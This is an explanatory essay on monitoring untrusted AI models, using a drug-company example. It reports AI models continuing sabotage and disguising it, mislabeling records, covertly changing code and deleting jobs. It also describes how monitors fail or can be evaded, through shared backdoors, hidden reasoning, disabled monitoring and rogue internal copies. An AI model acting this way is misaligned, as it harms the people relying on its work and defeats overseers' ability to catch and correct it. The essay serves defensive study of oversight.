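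When models rated their own patches in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch received a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response, mainly because the models rated faulty code too highly. In one setting, this bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the original one.

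Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and giving it more time to reason also had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the work itself, and weak or absent when researchers inserted work by another model or a person. A company that tests its monitor on a stored set of examples could therefore miss the bias completely.

The drug company should give its judge each letter in a new conversation, as outside text, which is an easy part of the remedy. Zhang and colleagues tried the opposite on Claude, with a self-assessment method where the model judges a conversation right after responding. But the 99% result is evidence only that a model can judge its own honest mistakes well under good conditions. Khullar and colleagues think the bias probably has different causes from deliberate collusion, though it affects a monitor's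 ratings similarly.

Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that traced AI judges' preference for their own text to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and their own text is the most predictable. Models with similar designs also favor each other's text. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, most judges choosing between pairs of responses favored those from their own model or family more than humans and control judges did.

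*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a contrary result. Its judges read accounts written by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and answered questions that had right answers. On one task, a judge running on the same small model scored 51.5% higher than it did with shuffled evidence, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family, scored 73.3% higher. The small judge may have been less able, which could hide a modest bias. But a much larger Qwen model had no advantage over DeepSeek either, scoring 0.840 against 0.857. Favoritism may matter less when a judge answers a definite question than when it picks the better of two texts. If so, the drug company should ask its judge whether a letter mentions any patient from another hospital, rather than whether the letter seems acceptable.

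A model's self-assessment is a poor guide for choosing between suppliers. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had 12 models audit their own inferences about users, and the models that reported fewer problems tended to have more of them according to an outside judge. The correlation was −0.60, which is uncertain with only 12 models.

### Faults that two models share

A fault that the monitor shares with the untrusted model can remove the protection altogether, whereas leniency only raises the miss rate somewhat. If the drug company's judge runs on the same supplier's file as the model that writes the letters, any backdoor in the file is in both. A hospital message containing the trigger could then make the letter-writing model leak information and the judge approve the leak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises a similar possibility about Claude, that a prompt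 that triggers misalignment in a model might plausibly work on its monitors too. Even without a shared fault, an untrusted model's text can influence any monitor that reads it.

The company can measure how much a second monitor adds. If the first misses a share *m* of leaks, and the second misses a share *c* of those same leaks, the pair misses

*m* × *c*.

Suppose the company plants 200 leaks and the first monitor misses 20, so its miss rate *m* is 10%. If the second monitor misses 2 of those 20, the pair misses 1% of all the leaks. If it misses 16 of them, adding the second monitor lowers the miss rate only from 10% to 8%. The share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses, *c*, is 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, and it could be 1 for a backdoor that both models share.

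A judge from another supplier should lower *c*, but the two models may still share an origin, because developers sometimes train models on text that a competitor's model wrote. The company would have to run the second judge on its own machines to avoid sending every draft to another outsider. Each extra judge also adds false alarms.

METR advised Anthropic to use several different language models for its important reviews, ideally with people verifying the results. Anthropic still relies heavily on Claude to check Claude, as it did in the transcript search behind Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

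### Anthropic's case for its monitors

Anthropic has published the most detailed defense of this practice. The Mythos Preview assessment considers whether Anthropic's monitors might systematically cooperate with the model to hide misalignment, and finds this unlikely. In the most important settings, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on the monitors' scores, so they could check transcripts the monitors hadn't flagged. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering.

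This is the right kind of check, but it provides little evidence about rare events. If researchers read 1,000 random transcripts and find no missed harm, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of missed harm is below about 3 in 1,000. They would almost certainly not find a missed leak that occurs once in a million transcripts.

Anthropic also built small tests in which a misaligned model, acting as a monitor, might overlook misconduct by another copy of itself. It saw no concerning behavior, but acknowledges that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model did most of the grading. METR objected to similar tests of Opus 4.6 on the grounds that models can probably recognize such scenarios as artificial.

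Anthropic had a reason to choose an older model as the monitor, since an older model has a longer record in real use than a new one. In its earlier report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it trusted evaluator models mainly because of dozens of hours of human review, but that Claude Opus 4.5's consistent behavior in real use gave some further assurance.

Anthropic then argues that a monitor can miss some attacks and still expose a hostile model, because the model would probably attack more than once. Suppose the model attacks with probability *p* at each of *n* good opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is

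*np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1).

If a model has *n* opportunities to attack and independently takes each with probability *p*, its chance of attacking exactly once is highest when *p* is 1/*n*. Even then, that chance falls toward 37% as *n* grows. The rest of the time, the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice. If the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each attack, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of two.

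The argument works well for harm that a company can reverse, and Anthropic limits it to that. It wouldn't help the drug company much, because catching the second leaked letter wouldn't undo the first leak. The argument also assumes that the attacks are independent. If they all exploit the same blind spot, the monitor may miss every one.

One experiment supports monitoring more directly. Anthropic trained a model to write flawed code only in circumstances that its pre-release audit didn't create. The audit missed this model, but monitoring detected the harmful behavior.

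Anthropic knows of weaknesses in its monitors and relies partly on the model not knowing about them. It acknowledges that its safeguards would be somewhat less effective if a skilled person had planted the misalignment, because that person could also plant instructions for getting past the monitor. Anthropic considers planted misalignment very unlikely in its own model. The drug company has less reason to be confident because it didn't train the model and can't rule this out.

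### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its March 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it was less satisfied with the reasoning. METR's confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and that evidence didn't come from Anthropic's tests or monitors.

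Two of METR's criticisms bear on the idea that a model is too weak to deceive. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities relied mainly on a staff survey, in which none of 16 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally thought this likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

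Anthropic had also measured how well the model could reason without writing its thoughts where a monitor could read them. It succeeded about half the time on math problems that take a person roughly three minutes. METR doubted that math was the right subject, because deciding to cheat takes very little thought and hiding that decision helps a lot. Leaking a single patient's treatment would also take less than three minutes' thought. METR also had preliminary results suggesting that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring with its written reasoning turned off.

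METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code from at least 10% of actions toward all of them, and have people try to break the review processes. By the later Mythos Preview assessment, one of Anthropic's monitors covered all output from the most common agent tools for most internal users. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

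Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its argument on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. Only later does it consider whether safeguards would limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public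 evidence suggested.

The October review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. As with METR's report on the four companies, any bias probably softened the criticism, so the doubts about monitoring deserve considerable weight.

Limited capability also stops being a reason for trust as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A company that trusts its arrangement because the untrusted model is too weak to beat the monitor needs to retest that assumption with every new model.

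### The people around the monitor

People can also defeat a good monitor, most simply by turning it off. Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview assessment that its setup had some simple ways to disable monitoring, though it thought the model was unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses. Anthropic is now building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The drug company should require two people to approve any change to the monitor's rules, keep a record of changes that neither approver can edit, and give the untrusted model no access to any of this. The gate should stay shut if the monitor stops for any reason.

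The people who review alerts may pay less attention than the company expects. Claude Code often asks Anthropic's staff to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple deception, probably because almost every command people saw was harmless. Most users also let the tool change code without asking. A reviewer at the drug company who sees two false alarms a day will have seen about 360 after six months, perhaps without a real leak. The company could occasionally plant leaks to give the reviewer something to find and to check whether the reviewer was still reading carefully.

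Reviewers also depend on the programs that choose what they see. At Anthropic, a second stage of automated filtering removes 95% of one monitor's alerts, and people then read about 50 trajectories a week. In a small test, that stage forwarded four of five planted transcripts to reviewers. But it did not forward two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both. The drug company has few enough alerts for a person to read them all, which avoids this problem.

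The hospitals can act as a further check, because a doctor who receives another hospital's patient record may well report it. Anthropic similarly counts on its users to report strange behavior. But an accomplice at the hospital wouldn't report the record, and neither would a reviewer at the drug company who was working with that accomplice. A second reviewer should therefore approve any held letter that mentions a patient's treatment, and nobody who reviews letters should be able to change where they go.

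### Evidence that would justify trust

The drug company could begin by testing the monitor on leaks in letters that the untrusted model itself wrote, sent through the live system. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that stored examples from elsewhere would make some monitors look better than they are. The company should report to its managers each judge's miss rate and the share of misses that the judges have in common. Staff should also try to change the rules or stop the monitor without approval, since a measured miss rate means little if one administrator can make the monitor miss everything.

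Outsiders should repeat these tests. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that two outsiders found several new weaknesses in three weeks of testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which should support much stronger conclusions than the October review could.

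Giving evaluators access doesn't by itself let anyone else check their conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators did a good job. For its November assessment of research acceleration, METR had the right to say whether redactions affected its findings, and it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, but it applies much less to a monitor's miss rate, which a company could usually publish without revealing how to evade the monitor.

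The company should also have doctors read a random sample of the letters the monitor has passed. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 contains a visible leak, they would have to read about 30,000 letters, or five months of the company's mail, without finding one.

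## Which harms never cross the boundary?

Monitoring at the boundary protects only against harm that has to cross it. Even if a drug company's monitor checks every outgoing message and never misjudges one, the company could still approve a dangerous drug because its model had filed reports of side effects under the wrong headings.

In Lampson's terms, the model has not performed as advertised, and the confinement problem does not cover that harm. Lampson assumed that people already knew how to stop a program from changing data it has no permission to access, but this does not protect the data it has permission to change. The drug company's model has only drafted letters so far, but a company with a capable model will probably want it to do more. Suppose it now also sorts reports of side effects, maintains the trial database and briefs the staff.

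### Confidentiality and integrity

A monitor at the exit can stop breaches of confidentiality, in which secrets travel from protected files to somebody outside who isn't entitled to them. It can't stop breaches of integrity, in which something untrusted influences records or programs that people rely on, making them incorrect or changing them improperly, because this can happen without any information leaving the company.

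The noninterference rule for secrets also works in reverse. For integrity, it requires that the untrusted model's behavior make no difference to a trusted record:

record(*m*₁) = record(*m*₂)

for any two ways, *m*₁ and *m*₂, that the model might behave. A database that the model can't write to satisfies this rule. A database that the model maintains can't, because the company wants the model's work to make a difference. The company therefore has to decide which differences to allow. For example, the model might suggest a category for each report but have no power to change the patient's number or the date.

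Many breaches of integrity are less serious than leaks, because a company can restore a damaged file from a backup but can't make a leaked secret private again. This holds only if somebody notices the damage before staff act on the damaged file.

### What the drug company's monitor would miss

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 patients on the drug develop serious liver problems, compared with 20 of the 1,000 on the placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the trial's safety board would probably take it seriously. But suppose the model files half of the liver reports as minor stomach complaints, without knowing who receives the drug. The board then sees 20 cases against 10. The drug still appears to double the risk, but chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% cutoff. The company tells hospitals that it has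 found no significant liver risk. The monitor checks that letter against the files and passes it because the two agree, even though the files are wrong.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report similar behavior in simulations, where AI agents mislabeled transcripts to influence later outcomes and covertly changed code. The scenarios were invented and high-stakes, so the results are evidence that models can do this, but they don't measure how often models would.

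A model may also continue sabotage that has already begun. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview by the UK AI Security Institute. The model did not start any sabotage when given a fresh research task. When testers started it partway through a sabotage attempt, it continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models did and often tried to disguise what it was doing. That rate may still be low, but the drug company should be careful about letting its model take over half-finished work that nobody has checked.

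The model could also damage the systems it works on, for example by deleting the temperature logs that show which batches are safe. The monitor might have no sign of this until a letter mentioned the missing log. Such damage can also be accidental, as when Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of Anthropic's computing jobs. Backups and least privilege would help, but a better monitor at the exit would not.

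If the model started a second copy of itself without permission, the gate would still stop that copy from mailing anything. But the copy might not be subject to the company's limits on each letter, and it could keep altering records for months.

Advice can do harm even when its readers are allowed to see the files. Suppose the safety board asks the model whether to pause the trial. The model could mention every relevant fact but describe the liver cases so mildly that the board lets the trial continue. The briefing contains nothing the board isn't allowed to see, and it never reaches the gate.

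Some output passes through the gate and causes harm only when somebody uses it. For example, the company might send hospitals a model-written dosing calculator that gives the wrong dose only for patients who weigh under 40 kg and have weak kidneys. A monitor can confirm that the calculator contains no patient records, but to find the fault, somebody would have to test it with data for such a patient.

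Revealing a secret inside the company can also do harm. In a drug trial, the doctors who assess patients must not know who receives the drug, because knowing could bias their judgment. If the model mentions a patient's treatment in an internal note that these doctors read, it damages the trial.

People can also carry secrets out in their heads, on paper or on a device. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recorder to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI staff found the recorder on September 30, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty,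 according to a November report by the news site Ifeng. A monitor that reads a model's messages cannot check what people say in a meeting room or carry out of it.

### Anthropic's nine pathways

AI developers face the same harms on a larger scale. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR and an internal review team agreed with that risk level, though they doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

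The full report, Anthropic (2025), describes nine pathways that are not catastrophes in themselves but could each make one more likely. For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave, how complex the hardest step would be, and how much its own monitoring and related safeguards would help. The last column of the table shows whether anything has to leave the organization for the harm to happen, and is not part of Anthropic's assessment.

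| Pathway | Frequency and complexity | Help from monitoring | Must anything leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread poor work on safety research | High, low | Weak | No |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low, high | Moderate | No |
| Code backdoors for future models to use | Low, high | Moderate | No |
| Poisoned training data for future models | Moderate, moderate | Moderate | No |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Low, low | Weak | Yes |
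| The model copies itself out and runs elsewhere | Low, high | Strong | Yes |
| Lasting unauthorized copies inside | Moderate, high | Weak | No |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | No |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High, moderate | Moderate | No |

Only two of the nine harms have to cross the boundary, Opus 4 copying itself out and Opus 4 leaking information. Anthropic expected its monitoring to help much more against the first. To copy itself out and keep running, Opus 4 would have had to complete a long series of difficult steps, and Anthropic thought it would probably reveal itself along the way. A leak takes only one simple action. Anthropic had tested for leaks in 11 scenarios, running each 10 times, and Opus 4 leaked nothing. Even if those 110 runs were independent, they would show only that the leak rate was probably below about 3%.

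Anthropic considered leaks the least well-mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. But it expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways would. It could not confidently rank the nine by likelihood and severity together. Although it knew the most about the model and its safeguards, it therefore couldn't say whether harms inside the company mattered more than leaks.

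Monitoring was also a weak defense against widespread poor work. A model that does a simple task badly may never write down a reason, which leaves a monitor nothing to find. Anthropic relied more on people taking part in all the critical research. It thought deliberately poor work was unlikely to more than triple the time an experiment took, but expected human involvement to offer less protection as agents took over more of the research. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data by August 2026. The protection is therefore probably weaker now.

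### From "very low" to "low"

By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped leaks that damage the developer from the list, leaving eight pathways, which the August report kept. Only one of them, the model copying itself out, requires anything to cross the boundary. Dropping leaks makes sense in a report about catastrophes, but the drug company shouldn't copy that choice, because leaking the placebo list is one of the most damaging things its model could do.

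On June 25, Anthropic corrected the document describing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to call their alignment risk "very low" throughout. Seven weeks later, the August report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its detailed arguments still supported "very low" for the pathways it had analyzed, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. So the new rating seems to reflect lower confidence in the evidence more than a discovery that a model was following one of the eight pathways.

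thezvi agrees with "low" but rejects Anthropic's claim that the eight pathways are a sufficient guide to the risk. Anthropic designed its defenses with those pathways in mind, so success against them is poor evidence about a harm that nobody listed.

The August analysis covers intentional harm and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. thezvi considers this too narrow, because much of the damage in OpenAI's incidents was a side effect of what its models were trying to do. The exclusion would be a serious mistake for the drug company, because a wrong dose harms the patient whether or not the model intended it.

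### Unauthorized copies inside AI companies

In its assessment of rogue deployments at four AI companies in February and March 2026, METR considered the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let an attempt succeed). It judged that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

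METR was judging what could have happened, and it did not report finding such a deployment. Its judgment still strongly supports the idea that monitoring the boundary isn't enough, because METR had inside access, including to the models' raw reasoning. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months, so the reassuring part of its conclusion may already be out of date. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

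In 2025, Anthropic rated monitoring a weak defense against lasting unauthorized copies. It took some further reassurance from the fact that computing power is valuable, so many employees might notice chips that were busy for no known reason and ask about them. If the drug company owns one server, it has a simpler version of this defense, because a second copy of the model would slow down work on the letters, and an engineer could compare the running programs with a short approved list. A company that rents a large and changing amount of cloud computing would find it much harder to detect a copy.

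### Does an attacker need something to leave?

Defenders of the perimeter can reply that corrupting a database doesn't by itself bring an intruder any money or information. A trader needs the interim results, a rival needs the formula and a thief needs the money. A company that controls its exits well removes most of the reason for breaking in.

The theft of about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in October 2026 partly supports this reply, because the attackers were active for months but got the money only when it left the exchange. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports the company's account of an attack that began in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance's security team found the software and replaced the machine, but the attackers had already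 obtained important information about the engineer and other developers. Binance blamed North Korean hackers, and North Korea denied responsibility.

Accounts of the Binance theft differ in how much emphasis they give AI. Binance listed its compromised internal AI tools as one technique among several, including fake job interviews and an advanced way of authorizing transactions. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* gives the tools a larger role. The expert, security executive Ori Segal, argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Both accounts can be true, because a new technique isn't necessarily the decisive one. Neither establishes whether the theft would have failed without the tool.

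The more useful lesson for the defender is that what left was money. A monitor that reads an AI tool's messages cannot stop a transfer that another system authorizes. An hourly limit on outgoing money would be the equivalent of an egress limit, and it would apply whichever tool the attackers had hijacked.

The reply works less well against attackers who profit from the damage itself. A short seller makes money when a share price falls. If one planted an instruction that made the model spoil the trial, the profit would come when the company announced the failure, and the monitor would have no reason to block an honest announcement. Somebody who destroyed the trial's files and demanded payment to restore them wouldn't need the model to send anything out either, because the company would pay through its own bank.

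The perimeter model doesn't work where there is no attacker. A language model that files reports carelessly gains nothing by it, and an accidental fault from training may not serve anyone's purpose.

Harms inside the perimeter also require fewer conditions than a leak does. Of Matsuoka's five conditions for a leak, falsifying a record requires only the trigger and the authority to act, and closing the exit removes neither. An accident may not even require the trigger.

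If a share *w* of the company's expected losses requires something to leave, and its exit controls prevent a share *e* of those losses, the controls prevent

*w* × *e*

of the total. With *w* at 60% and *e* at 90%, they prevent 54%. Even perfect controls would prevent only 60%. For a model that does nothing except draft letters, *w* might be close to 100%. It falls each time the company gives the model another job inside the zone, even if the exit stays exactly as it was.

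### Measuring the harms inside

Counting incidents would be a poor way to estimate *w* because it would exaggerate the share of harm that comes from obvious damage. Staff notice a deleted database within hours, but a leak may leave no trace, and poor work looks like ordinary error. Companies could make their incident reports more useful by recording what each incident cost, how they found it and whether the harm required anything to cross the boundary. For an attack like the one on Binance, they should also say whether it would probably have failed without the AI tool.

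The drug company can measure some inside harms directly. Doctors who don't know which patients receive the drug could reclassify a random sample of the side-effect reports without seeing the model's categories. A statistician with access to the placebo list could then compare the model's error rates in the two groups. If the model misfiled 4% of reports about patients on the drug and 2% about patients on the placebo, the company would need about 1,100 reports from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Errors that favor the drug would be a reason to investigate, but they wouldn't prove sabotage, since the drug's side effects may be harder to classify. Equal error rates wouldn't prove the work safe either, because halving the liver cases in both groups was enough to hide the risk.

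To test how the model's advice affects decisions, the company could take past safety questions with known outcomes and give some reviewers the model's briefing and others a doctor's. If reviewers who read the model's briefing more often chose to continue a trial that should have stopped, the advice would be doing harm that no record of outgoing messages could show.
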